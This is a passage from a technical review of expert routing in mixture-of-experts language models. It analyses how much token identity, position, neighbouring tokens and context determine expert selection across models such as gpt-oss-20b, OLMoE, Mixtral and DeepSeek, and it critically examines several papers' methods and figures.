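Both models select an eighth of their experts for each token, so a predictor that always answers "selected" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.125 and an F1 score of 0.22. Knowing the token raises the score only to about 0.30 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, but to 0.56 in OLMoE.

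Comparison with this floor slightly understates how well the table does, because the table predicts only the experts that a token most often went to and so can't answer "selected" for all of them. If it predicts exactly k experts for every token, it makes as many predictions as there are real selections, so precision equals recall over the whole layer and F1 is roughly the share of real selections that it predicts. (Macro-F1 averages over experts, which changes the figure somewhat.) Under this assumption, the table correctly predicts about 1.9 of the four selected experts at layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 of the four at layer 12, compared with 0.5 for random choice at either layer. In OLMoE, it correctly predicts about 4.5 of eight, compared with one for random choice.

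So even at the best layers in the table, the token leaves close to half of the choice unexplained. Some of the rest can be predicted from the hidden vector. Lasy and colleagues reached 0.73 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b using features of that vector.

These scores are compatible with the plots in OpenMoE. Suppose that a token in gpt-oss-20b goes to its four most frequent experts on 70%, 50%, 40% and 30% of its occurrences, and to each of the other 28 on 7.5%. A bar chart would show four tall bars and look like strong specialisation. But a table that always predicts those four experts would get only 1.9 of the four selections right on average, or 47.5%, which is about the unigram table's score at layer 4.

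A lookup score can underestimate how much the token determines the choice of experts. A million tokens contain, on average, only about five occurrences of each entry in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary, so the table has little data for rare tokens. This lack of data can't explain the differences between layers, since the same tokens gave scores of 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.296 at layer 12.

The score can also be too high as a measure of how much the router relies on the token itself. A word like "diode" mostly occurs in texts about electronics. If the router responded to the subject and ignored the word, a table with a row for "diode" would still predict the experts chosen for that word well.

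Adding the previous token raised every score by 0.04 to 0.07. These gains may understate the previous token's influence because the table covers so few pairs.

### Why the models may differ

Wang and colleagues reject the idea that routing is independent of context, partly because gpt-oss-20b routed the same word to different experts in different contexts, especially in later layers. They believe OpenMoE's routing was context-independent because the model was insufficiently trained.

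This has some merit, because OpenMoE was a weak model. Xue and colleagues report that it scored about 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. If a network extracts little information from context, its router has little contextual information to use.

But the amount of training doesn't explain the differences between the models very well. OpenMoE's main version trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and its routing preferences for the two tokens Xue and colleagues tracked were already in place at the first checkpoint and did not fade. DeepSeekMoE, trained on two trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. OLMoE trained on about five trillion, judging by the batch size Lasy and colleagues give, and the token predicts its routing at layer 11 better than it predicts gpt-oss-20b's routing at any layer in the table.

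OLMoE's public checkpoints would allow a direct test. If too little training causes token-based routing, the unigram score should fall as training continues.

Depth does not explain the gap between OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b either. OLMoE scores 0.564 at layer 11 of 16, and gpt-oss-20b scores 0.343 at layer 16 of 24, a similar relative depth. Part of the gap may arise because OLMoE's smaller vocabulary gives its table more occurrences per entry. Lasy and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's routing is easier to characterise. A larger network may also put more contextual information into the hidden vector, but these two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish that.

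### Parts of speech

If related tokens share experts, the experts a token uses should indicate whether it is a noun, a verb or a punctuation mark. Antoine and colleagues tested this in six models, using 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) labeled by part of speech. Each token took the label of its word, so both halves of "humanities" counted as nouns.

They first measured specialisation layer by layer. For each part of speech, they found the k experts that handled the most of its tokens and calculated what share of its tokens went to those experts. Then they trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts that processed it across all layers.

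| Model | Experts (k) | Share handled by the top k experts | Share if all experts were equally used | Accuracy of part of speech from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 16 (4) | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 (2) | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 (2) | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 64 (6) | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 (4) | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
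| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 (8) | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

The shares are averages over layers and parts of speech, and some categories were far more concentrated than others. The top two experts handled 84.5% of punctuation in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, but at most 61.2% of nouns in any layer.

Comparing these shares with equal use can overstate specialisation, because two experts that are busy on this kind of text for any reason will handle a large share of every part of speech. Antoine and colleagues also used a measure without this problem, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix of parts of speech at each expert and the mix in the whole corpus. It is zero if the two mixes are the same, however busy the expert is. The average over experts and layers ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE, so experts do differ in the parts of speech they receive.

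The experts chosen for a token may predict its part of speech because the router responds to grammatical role, or because it responds to the token's identity, which largely determines part of speech. Antoine and colleagues found that a table giving each word its most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. Predictions from the chosen experts were less accurate in all six models, so their accuracy doesn't show that the routing contains grammatical information beyond the word itself.

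They split the data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and the test set, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. The network could learn which experts "table" usually goes to, and that "table" is usually a noun, even if nothing in the routing marks nouns in general. Testing on words left out of the training set would have ruled this out, as would testing only on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

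OLMoE's last place is surprising because its routing is fairly predictable from the token. The format of the network's input may partly explain it. For Mixtral, the input was a list of 64 numbers, two for each of 32 layers, which suggests that each expert was represented by its index. If so, the input represented experts 36 and 37 as close together, although the numbering is arbitrary. This would reduce accuracy most in models with many experts, and the three models with 60 or more experts had the lowest accuracy.

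### Recovering the text from the experts

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* attempts the strictest form of the reverse task, recovering the exact token. Nuriyev and Kulp were interested in privacy, and asked whether someone who can observe which experts a model runs could reconstruct what a user wrote.

Researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and recorded the four experts selected for each token at each of the 24 layers. A three-layer network given the selections for one token at a time identified the token 63.1% of the time and had it among its ten best guesses 84.3% of the time. A larger decoder given the selections for all 32 tokens together identified 91.2% of the tokens in text it had not seen in training.

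The decoders combine selections from 24 layers, so they can recover the token accurately even if it only weakly influences each selection. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the token controls the routing. Identifying one vocabulary entry takes at most log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits. One layer's selection provides at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and all 24 layers together provide at most about 363. The model uses some selections more often than others, which lowers these figures, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the actual amounts for the layers add up to 206 bits, or 8.6 per layer on average. This total is still an upper bound, because selections at different layers reveal some of the same information.

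Suppose each selection contained only one bit about the token, independent of the bits at other layers, and context determined the rest. Twenty-four layers would together supply 24 bits, in principle more than enough to identify any token, even though less than an eighth of the information in a typical selection would be about the token.

The same accuracy could also arise if the selections in a few layers depended almost entirely on the token while those in the other layers ignored it. Recovery from all 24 layers can't distinguish these cases, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with fewer layers.

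The token alone predicts the experts at layer 12 poorly, with an F1 of about 0.30, even though the experts chosen at all layers together are usually enough to identify the token.

Two features of the experiment also made tokens easier to recover. The pieces of text were short, so each token had at most 31 others before it, and context could alter the routing less than in a long document. The decoder that reached 91.2% could also use neighbouring tokens. If it had decoded "the United" and the next token's expert selections were ambiguous, it could still predict "States" because that word often follows. The 63.1% result is therefore the better guide to what a single token's routing reveals. Even that result may partly reflect the subject of the text, since the selections might indicate the subject and so make some tokens more likely than others.

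### Routing by the token alone

Xue and colleagues concluded from their findings that, if routing hardly depends on context, developers could remove the trainable router after warm-up. Roller and colleagues had already built a model without a learned router in *Hash Layers* (2021), and Xue and colleagues describe its results as promising compared with learned routing.

A hash function converts one number to another by a fixed rule that has nothing to do with meaning. A crude one divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and keeps the remainder. With 256 experts, token 1,000 would always go to expert 232 and token 1,001 to expert 233.

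*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large models that use this method in some of their layers. The smaller has 43 layers with 256 routed experts each, and the larger has 61 layers with 384 each. Both select six experts per token. A predefined hash function of the token's number selects the experts in the first three layers, and a learned router selects them in the rest. The previous generation, DeepSeek-V3, had ordinary feed-forward networks in its first few layers.

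In those three layers, the token alone determines which experts are chosen. A complete unigram table would therefore predict the choice with an F1 of 1, and adding the previous token couldn't improve the prediction. The experts still process a vector that attention has updated, so their output for "bank" can depend on the rest of the sentence.

Xue and colleagues observed that "have", "has" and "had" shared an expert in OpenMoE. A linear router tends to keep related words together because it has to give similar scores to similar vectors, whereas hash routing scatters them arbitrarily.

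DeepSeek's design suggests that a strong model can do without contextual routing in its first few layers. It isn't evidence that learned routers in those layers ignore context, and it doesn't show how much a model would lose by using hash routing in every layer. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) included a hash-routed model among its baselines, and the DeepSeekMoE model, which used a learned router, performed substantially better. But it also activated more parameters per token (0.3 billion against 0.2 billion), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the router.

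DeepSeek seems to have dropped hash routing since. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), all the feed-forward layers of the newer model use the standard DeepSeekMoE design. But whether a token comes from an image or from text still affects the choice directly, because the model keeps separate load-balancing biases for the two kinds. An image token and a text token with identical hidden vectors could therefore go to different experts.

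## Position in the sequence and neighbouring tokens

Hash routing chooses experts using only the token's vocabulary ID. A learned router scores experts using a vector that attention has already updated, and attention depends on the tokens' positions as well as their identities.

### How position reaches the router

Current models such as OLMoE and gpt-oss add no position vector to the residual stream, but a token's place in the text still affects its hidden vector. One reason is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head weights all the tokens so far equally, and the first token has a value of 1 along some direction while the others have 0. At position n, the head adds 1/n along that direction, which is 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.001 at the thousandth. A router could read this number like any other component of the hidden vector.

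Rotary embeddings add information about distance. Before attention compares two tokens, it rotates the query vector of the token at position m by an angle mθ and the key vector of the token at position n by nθ, with a different θ for each pair of coordinates. The dot product then depends on the positions only through (m − n)θ. The rotation changes how much each earlier token contributes, but it isn't applied to the value vectors that attention copies. Adding 1,000 to every position number would leave all the hidden vectors unchanged, because every distance would stay the same. So the model can represent a token's position only relative to something in the text, such as its beginning.

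The first token is easy to identify because its hidden vector usually has a few very large entries, known as massive activations. Researchers call this token an attention sink because many attention heads put their weight on it when there is no useful information to retrieve. Wang and colleagues plotted distances between hidden vectors against distances between router logits in five models, and the pairs that included the first token were separate from the other pairs.

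Normalisation probably strengthens the effect on routing. If one of 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the others are about 1, dividing by the root mean square turns them into about 45 and 0.045. The router's input then points in nearly the same direction whatever the first word is, unless the learned gains shrink the large entry. *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that many models use specialised experts at the very start of the input, which this nearly constant direction would explain. However, some models put a special marker there, so token identity could produce the same result. Placing ordinary words first and the marker later would distinguish the two explanations.

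### Does routing vary with position?

Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argue in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* that routers use a token's position as well as its meaning. They studied OLMoE and two versions of Switch, an older encoder-decoder model that sends each token to one expert, on text from the SlimPajama corpus.

The main experiment tested whether a logistic regression, a linear classifier, could be trained to predict a token's position in a 256-token sequence from the vector that enters OLMoE's first router.

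| What the classifier predicted | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even position | 2 | 49.9% | 50% |
| Half of the sequence | 2 | 91.7% | 50% |
| Quarter of the sequence | 4 | 75.9% | 25% |
| Block of 16 tokens | 16 | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 256 | 3.6% | 0.4% |

A token's rough position is therefore available after one round of attention. Bershatsky and Oseledets attribute this to the slowly rotating parts of the rotary embedding, but any quantity that changes steadily along the text, such as the 1/n signal above, would give a similar table. A linear classifier can use such a quantity to separate early tokens from late ones, but not odd positions from even ones, because those alternate with every token.

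Position information could still lie mostly in the router-blind component, where Ye and colleagues found it easier to recover. Bershatsky and Oseledets describe recoverable position as only a necessary condition for the spatial patterns they propose.

They also measured how often the models used each expert at each position, which tests more directly whether routing depends on position. In Switch, some experts were used much more often than others, with long runs of repeated use. In OLMoE, the rates fluctuated around an average. So the model in which they could recover position showed no clear sign of sending early and late tokens to different experts. They suggest that the models differ because Switch uses one expert per token, or possibly because of a software bug.

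Xue and colleagues found that position had a modest effect on routing in OpenMoE. Some experts were chosen more often at certain positions, and tokens at consecutive positions tended to go to similar experts. But position concentrated routing on particular experts less than token identity did.

Both analyses average over all tokens at each position, which can hide an effect of position. Suppose that late in a text "the" moves from expert 1 to expert 2, while "of", equally common, moves from expert 2 to expert 1. Position would then change the routing of both words, but each expert's share of the tokens would stay the same. A better analysis would compare the routing of the same token at different positions.

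An average can also suggest a position effect where there is none. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) reports that tokens early in a sentence are more likely to trigger "driver experts" in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. The paper identifies these experts by perturbing the routing scores and measuring how much the model's output distribution changes. English sentences tend to open with articles, pronouns and names, so a router that responded only to the word would also route sentence openings differently. In the first sentence of the input, the massive activation of the first token may also contribute.

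### Separating position from content

Content varies with position in whole documents, as it does in sentences. Titles and import statements come early, while references come late. If a researcher takes each sequence from the start of a document, a probe can partly infer position from content, and expert use can change along the text even if the router uses no positional information.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) concludes that routing is semantic and "not positional", based on one example in an unusual model with 1,024 experts in each layer. The word "bank" comes third in both "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The experts chosen in the two phrases overlapped by 14% in each of the first two layers and 33% in the next, counting shared experts as a fraction of all those used in either phrase. Because the position was the same, the difference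 must come from the other words, but the example can't show whether position also affects routing.

The missing control is to test the same passage at different positions. One could place it after randomly chosen filler text of different lengths, so that the filler's subject averages out, and count how often each token's experts change. However, the filler would also change what the passage's tokens can attend to. A cleaner version would leave every word in place and change only the position numbers, for example by inserting a gap of 1,000 between the first token and the rest. This would increase the first token's distance from the others in the attention calculation.

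To test whether the router reads position directly, one could average out the directions a probe uses to detect position and see whether the router's selections change. Neither Bershatsky and Oseledets nor Xue and colleagues ran such a test.

### Consecutive tokens in Mixtral

Neighbouring tokens often go to the same experts. Jiang and colleagues measured how often consecutive tokens in Mixtral shared experts, using eight collections of text from the Pile. The table gives the average over the collections, with the range in brackets.

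| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 14.1% (13.6–14.9%) | 48.0% (44.9–49.9%) |
| 15 | 26.4% (23.6–28.4%) | 63.7% (61.6–67.0%) |
| 31 (last) | 22.7% (19.7–26.3%) | 50.9% (44.5–53.6%) |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 46.4% |

If experts were chosen at random, two consecutive tokens would have the same first choice one time in eight. The second column counts both of the experts chosen for each token. The probability that the next token gets neither of the previous token's two experts is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%, so the two tokens would share at least one expert about 46% of the time.

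Both rates are close to chance in the first layer and clearly above it in the middle, though the effect is moderate. A first-choice rate of 26.4% would result if about one token in six were routed to the previous token's expert and the rest were routed at random. Uneven use of the experts can also produce repeats, but one expert would have to receive nearly half of all first choices for this to explain the whole rate at layer 15.

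Jiang and colleagues found that the same expert often processed all the tokens of a multi-token word, such as "self" in Python code, and that indentation tokens always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Repeated tokens can't explain much of the overall pattern, though. A router that sends identical tokens to the same expert would also repeat experts in the first layer, but the repeat rate there is only 14.9% for code, the highest of the eight collections.

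Word pieces are harder to rule out as an explanation. The pieces of a word are different tokens, so they may get different experts at first and similar ones after attention has combined them. If one pair of consecutive tokens in six lay inside a word, and such pairs always shared their first-choice expert, this alone would produce the rate at layer 15. Separate rates for pairs inside a word and pairs that cross a word boundary would test this, but Jiang and colleagues don't report them.

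### Longer stretches of text

Expert sharing between tokens that continues well past the end of a word needs another explanation. Liang and colleagues studied such stretches because they matter for expert offloading, in which a phone or laptop without enough fast memory for all the experts keeps some in slower storage and loads them when needed. Offloading works best if a stretch of text keeps using the same few experts.

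Liang and colleagues call this property local routing consistency. They measure how well one could predict routing if one had to label each expert as either active or inactive for the whole of each segment of m consecutive tokens. They compute the best possible F1 under this rule, with full knowledge of the router's actual selections. Labelling an expert active in a segment helps only if it processes at least m/2 × F1 of the segment's tokens. With 16-token segments and an F1 of 0.5, that is at least four tokens.

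They applied the measure to 20 models and 22,528 texts of 512 tokens each. For comparison, the last column below gives the score that would result if the router chose experts independently for each token and every expert were equally likely to be chosen.

| Model | Share of experts active | Score for 16-token segments | Score under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
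| OLMoE | 1/8 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1/4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 3/32 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| OpenMoE | 1/16 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Mixtral's raw score is close to those of Qwen3 and OLMoE, but it is barely above Mixtral's random level, while Qwen3's score is far above its own. Neighbouring tokens are usually different, so OpenMoE's low score fits Xue and colleagues' finding that its routing depends mainly on the token. DeepSeekMoE, in which they found the same kind of specialisation, is also fairly close to random choice.

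Results for longer segments suggest that word pieces play a minor role in OLMoE. It scores 0.65 for segments of 4 tokens, 0.51 for 16, 0.46 for 64 and 0.43 for 256. Random expert choice would score about 0.46, 0.32, 0.25 and 0.23, so the gap is close to 0.2 at every length. Whatever makes nearby tokens share experts must therefore last for hundreds of tokens.

Part of the gap exists because OLMoE uses some experts more than others in all texts, which raises the score even if neighbouring tokens have no influence. LLaMA-MoE-v2 is an extreme case. It scores 0.78 because it activates one group of experts almost constantly. In OLMoE, the unevenness that Liang and colleagues measured would raise the random score for 256 tokens to only about 0.3.

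The rest most likely comes from the subject or type of text. In many of the models, the experts that favoured particular kinds of text, such as scientific papers or code, also had the most consistent runs. Experts that favoured particular input tokens mostly showed no such tendency, or the opposite one. Consistency peaked in the middle layers of most models, and Bershatsky and Oseledets also found the longest runs of repeated expert use in the middle of OLMoE.

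A text about chemistry repeats chemical words, so even a router that responded only to individual tokens would use the experts for those words more often in that text. Consistent expert use within a text therefore doesn't show that the router reads the subject directly. Shuffling the words partly tests this, because it keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order. Wang and colleagues shuffled and reversed 16 web texts and found that the router's highest softmax probability fell on average. If only the token mattered, the average would have stayed the same, so word order must affect the router's logits. They didn't report whether neighbouring tokens still shared experts after the shuffle, which would show how much of the consistency comes from vocabulary alone.

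Training also affects how long the runs last. Liang and colleagues trained small models similar to OLMoE, changing one setting at a time. The standard version scored 0.44 for 16-token segments. Multiplying the weight of the load-balancing loss by ten lowered the score to 0.36, and replacing two routed experts with shared ones lowered it to 0.39. Removing the balancing loss raised it to 0.56, although much of that increase may come from heavy use of a few experts. Load balancing may therefore cause short runs, just as it may cause the weak relation between routing and topic.

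Liang and colleagues also compared segments from different positions. In most models, the scores were nearly constant except at the start of the input. Tokens late in a text therefore share experts with their neighbours about as much as earlier tokens do. Late tokens could still use different experts from earlier ones, so it remains open whether position affects the choice.

### Late tokens and full experts

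Some models limit how many tokens an expert may process, so that no processor has to wait for an overloaded one. When an expert is full, the layer drops any further tokens assigned to it. A dropped token gets no output from that expert and continues along the residual stream. Because the layer fills each expert in token order, later tokens are the most likely to be dropped.

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and the router scores it highest for the tokens at positions 1, 4 and 7. The expert processes the first two, and the layer drops the one at position 7. Even if the tokens at positions 4 and 7 have identical hidden vectors, and so identical logits, only the one at position 4 reaches the expert. This effect of position comes entirely from the capacity limit, which lets earlier tokens affect what happens to a later one without changing its hidden vector.

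Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE tended to drop tokens late in a sequence, and named this pattern "Drop-towards-the-End". On text similar to the training data, the model dropped only a small share of tokens, even beyond position 1,500. On multilingual text and chatbot instructions, it dropped a large share of later tokens. The researchers think this happened because the router had learned early in training to balance its load on a different mixture of text. Fine-tuning on instructions made no significant difference.

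They suspect that dropping tokens also hurt OpenMoE in longer conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, fell from 4.69 in the first turn to 3.26 in the second. But the score of TinyLLaMA, which has no experts and so drops no tokens, fell slightly more, from 4.08 to 2.54, so the decline may have other causes.

Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE normally process every token. When Xue and colleagues added a capacity limit to them, they too dropped more tokens towards the end of the input. The routers were unchanged, so the limit alone caused the pattern.

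Capacity may also explain some of the position effects in Switch. Bershatsky and Oseledets ran it with a limit of 64 tokens per expert and plotted expert use over the first 512 tokens. In the version with 16 experts, an even share would be 32 tokens, so an expert that was assigned more than twice its share would reach the limit before the end of the text. If their counts exclude dropped tokens, that expert's rate would fall late in the text even if routing did not depend on position. Recording the logits before the limit applies would avoid this problem.

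## Whether the same word is routed differently in different contexts

The most direct test of whether context matters is to keep a token fixed and change the text around it. If the router's scores change, the surrounding text must be the cause, because nothing else differs. The test doesn't show which property of the text caused the change. For example, if "bank" appears in a sentence about rivers and in another about loans, the sentences differ in topic, in their other words and often in length, as well as in what "bank" means.

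### How context gets into the scores

In the first layer we can separate the contribution of context from that of the token. Let xₜ be the embedding of the token at position t. Attention adds a weighted sum of content from the tokens so far:

hₜ = xₜ + Σₛ aₜₛ · vₛ, with s running from 1 to t

Here aₜₛ is the attention weight that the token at position t gives to the one at position s, and vₛ is the content that attention copies from there. The router is linear, so before normalisation each expert's score splits in the same way:

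wᵢ · hₜ = wᵢ · xₜ + Σₛ aₜₛ (wᵢ · vₛ)

The first term is the same every time the token occurs, and only the sum varies with context. Normalisation rescales the scores but keeps their order.

Suppose "bank" itself contributes 2.0 to expert 1's score and 1.5 to expert 2's. If attention to "river" adds 0.8 to expert 2's score and nothing to expert 1's, expert 2 leads by 2.3 to 2.0. If it added only 0.3, expert 1 would still lead. Context therefore changes the selection only when it shifts the scores by more than the gap created by the token itself. Separating the two contributions is less useful in later layers, because xₜ already contains what earlier layers took from the context.

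The sum covers only the tokens so far, so in "the bank of the river" the router can't use "river" when it chooses experts for "bank". An experiment that puts the informative word after the target would therefore miss the effect of context on the target's routing.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Most of these experiments report how many experts two selections share, so we need to know how many two unrelated selections would share by chance. If each selection consists of k experts chosen at random from E, each expert in the first has a k/E chance of being in the second, so the two share k²/E experts on average.

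Many papers use the Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If two selections share s experts, it is

J = s / (2k − s)

| Model | Experts (k) | Expected number in common | Jaccard similarity for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 (2) | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 (4) | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 1 | 0.067 |
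| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 (8) | 0.25 | 0.016 |

An overlap of 0.14 is about the chance level in Mixtral but about nine times the chance level in DeepSeek-R1. The average Jaccard similarity over many random pairs is slightly higher than the value in the last column, for example 0.18 for Mixtral.

These figures assume that the model uses all experts equally often. If it selects expert e for a share pₑ of tokens, two unrelated tokens have Σₑ pₑ² experts in common on average, and this number grows as use becomes more uneven. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, found an extreme case in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. While the model wrote C programs, one expert in layer 14 was among the selected eight for 67% of tokens. That expert alone adds 0.67², or 0.45, to the expected number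 in common, whereas all 256 experts together would give 0.25 under equal use. Even if the model used the other 255 equally, the total would be about 0.66. Comparing a measured overlap with the equal-use figure can therefore exaggerate how far it exceeds chance.

### Words used in different senses

In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) tested whether routing ignores context, as Xue and colleagues had concluded from OpenMoE. They used five versions of Switch, with 8 to 128 experts per layer. Switch runs only one expert per token, so they compared the router's softmax probabilities for two words instead of counting shared experts.

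They first used SCWS, a dataset of word pairs with a sentence for each word and human ratings of how similar the two words are in meaning. The table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and the similarity of the two words' routing probabilities, with and without the sentences. A correlation of 1 means both rank the word pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Experts per layer | Encoder, words alone | Encoder, in sentences | Decoder, words alone | Decoder, in sentences |
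|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.318 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| 32 | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.256 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.376 |
| 128 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.256 |
| Average | 0.277 | 0.379 | 0.214 | 0.230 |

Context raised the average correlation by 0.10 in the encoder but only 0.02 in the decoder. One likely reason is that an encoder attends to the whole sentence, while a decoder attends only to what came before.

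Arnold and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity to context increases with the number of experts. In the encoder, context raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.08 with up to 32 experts and by 0.14 to 0.16 with 64 or 128. But the correlation in sentences was highest with 32 experts, and the 128-expert version gained the most partly because its correlation on words alone was so low. In the decoder, context cut the correlation in half with 32 experts and raised it by about 0.1 with 64 and 128. I'd expect a real trend to be smoother, although five models are too few to tell.

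Only 8% of the pairs in SCWS consist of the same word twice, so these correlations provide little evidence about how context affects routing when the token is fixed. WiC (Words in Context) keeps the word fixed by pairing two sentences that use it in either the same sense or different senses. The routing probabilities were more similar when the sense was the same, and again the difference was larger in the encoder. But the similarities for same-sense and different-sense pairs overlapped a lot, and many words used in different senses were still routed in nearly the same way. Words with more dictionary meanings were not significantly more sensitive to context.

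The researchers caution that models trained only to predict the next word may behave differently from Switch. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used WiC on three such models, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Mixtral. After each sentence, they asked the model to define the target word "in this context", then began its answer with a fixed sentence that ended in that word. The whole example sentence therefore comes before the occurrence they examined, which solves the problem of word order. The words immediately before that occurrence also stay the same, so any difference in routing has to come from earlier text.

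They counted the experts in common for 1,000 sentence pairs and rescaled the count so that models with different numbers of experts could be compared:

score = (observed − k²/E) / (k − k²/E)

The score is 0 if the overlap is at chance level and 1 if the two selections are identical. For example, if DeepSeek-R1 chose eight experts for a word in each sentence and five were the same, the score would be (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

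In all three models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both contexts, with p-values below 0.0001. With this many pairs, though, even a small difference can be highly significant. The t-statistics give a better idea of the size of the difference. Assuming the pairs were split evenly, with 500 of each kind, we can multiply the t-statistics by √(1/500 + 1/500) to get the differences in standard deviations.

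| Model | Experts (k) | t | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that a same-sense pair overlaps more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 (8) | 12.1 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 (2) | 11.1 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 (2) | 7.8 | 0.49 | 64% |

The last column compares a random same-sense pair with a random different-sense pair, assuming normally distributed scores, so 50% would mean no effect. Word sense clearly makes a difference on average, but the overlap is not enough to tell reliably whether a particular pair shares a sense.

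Olson and colleagues suggest that semantic routing emerges with scale, since the gap grew with model size. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's larger number of experts or its training might explain this instead. The number of experts can't explain the difference between the two Mixtral models, which both choose 2 of 8 experts. Averaging over eight experts per layer instead of two also reduces noise, and that alone would raise DeepSeek-R1's t-statistic.

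The effect could be smaller in ordinary text, because the experiment's prompt asks for the word's meaning, which may make the model represent that meaning more strongly at the target word than it usually would. Also, two sentences that use "bank" in the financial sense are probably both about money, so the router may be responding to that shared subject rather than to the word's sense.

The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), concentrates on models with more than 100 billion parameters and adds the reverse experiment, which keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with similar or dissimilar alternatives. Expert overlap again differed significantly between the two conditions. Fixing the context removes differences in subject between the sentences, but the result is weaker evidence that context affects routing. Words with similar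 meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so even a router that ignored context could produce the same result.

### "Apple", "bank" and other single cases

Wang and colleagues based their objection to OpenMoE partly on the word "apple", which they gave gpt-oss-20b in an everyday context and a coding context. Most of the experts chosen for the word were the same in the first layer, but fewer were in later layers. They found a similar pattern when they counted how often each expert was active over a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The plots show that context can change which experts are chosen, but they don't give an average over words or compare two everyday contexts, which would also change some of the experts.

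The model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* chooses four experts at each of three routing steps within a layer. The Jaccard similarities of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3% between "bank" as in a river and "bank" as in a central bank therefore mean that the two uses share one, one and two experts.

The paper reports that the same token uses 86% different experts in this example, which is correct for the first two steps. But two random selections would share only 16/1,024, or about 0.016, experts on average, so sharing even one is far above chance. Part of the choice therefore stayed the same even though the meaning changed. According to the paper, the few shared experts mainly handle function words and grammar.

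This result comes from one word in two phrases, in a specially built model with only 76 to 84 million parameters. Each expert has a single hidden unit, and the router compares directions in a 64-dimensional space instead of using an ordinary linear map. A useful comparison would be the expert overlap between "muddy river bank" and, say, "grassy river bank", where "bank" has the same meaning. If those phrases also shared one expert in four, the difference in meaning would not explain the result.

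Ye and colleagues report another case of this kind, in which three uses of the colon take different paths through the experts.

### The same tokens in different tasks and domains

Single examples can't show whether context systematically affects the routing of ordinary tokens such as punctuation. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing at markers that recur in every answer. One comparison used the marker that ends a Qwen model's turn, in answers to ten competition mathematics problems. When each answer was matched with the answers whose routing at that marker was most similar, fewer than 5% of the matches came from a different problem. With equal numbers of answers per problem, about 90% of random matches would.

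One test on gpt-oss compared the markers that open the final answer across low, medium and high reasoning effort. Fewer than 1% of a marker's neighbours came from another effort level, whereas about two thirds would by chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues recorded the experts used while the model predicted a fixed marker, when the router's input came from the token before it. In the Qwen test, that earlier token is the last one of the written answer and may differ from problem to problem, so routing by that token alone could separate some of the problems. The gpt-oss test covers a sequence of markers, so every input token after the first is fixed too. But higher effort usually means a longer chain of reasoning before the markers, so distance from the start of the text could account for some of the separation.

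Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, fixed the input tokens. They ran six models on nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they ranked the individual neurons inside the experts by how much they contributed to the layer's output, and kept the top 6.25%. The contribution of neuron i in expert e is

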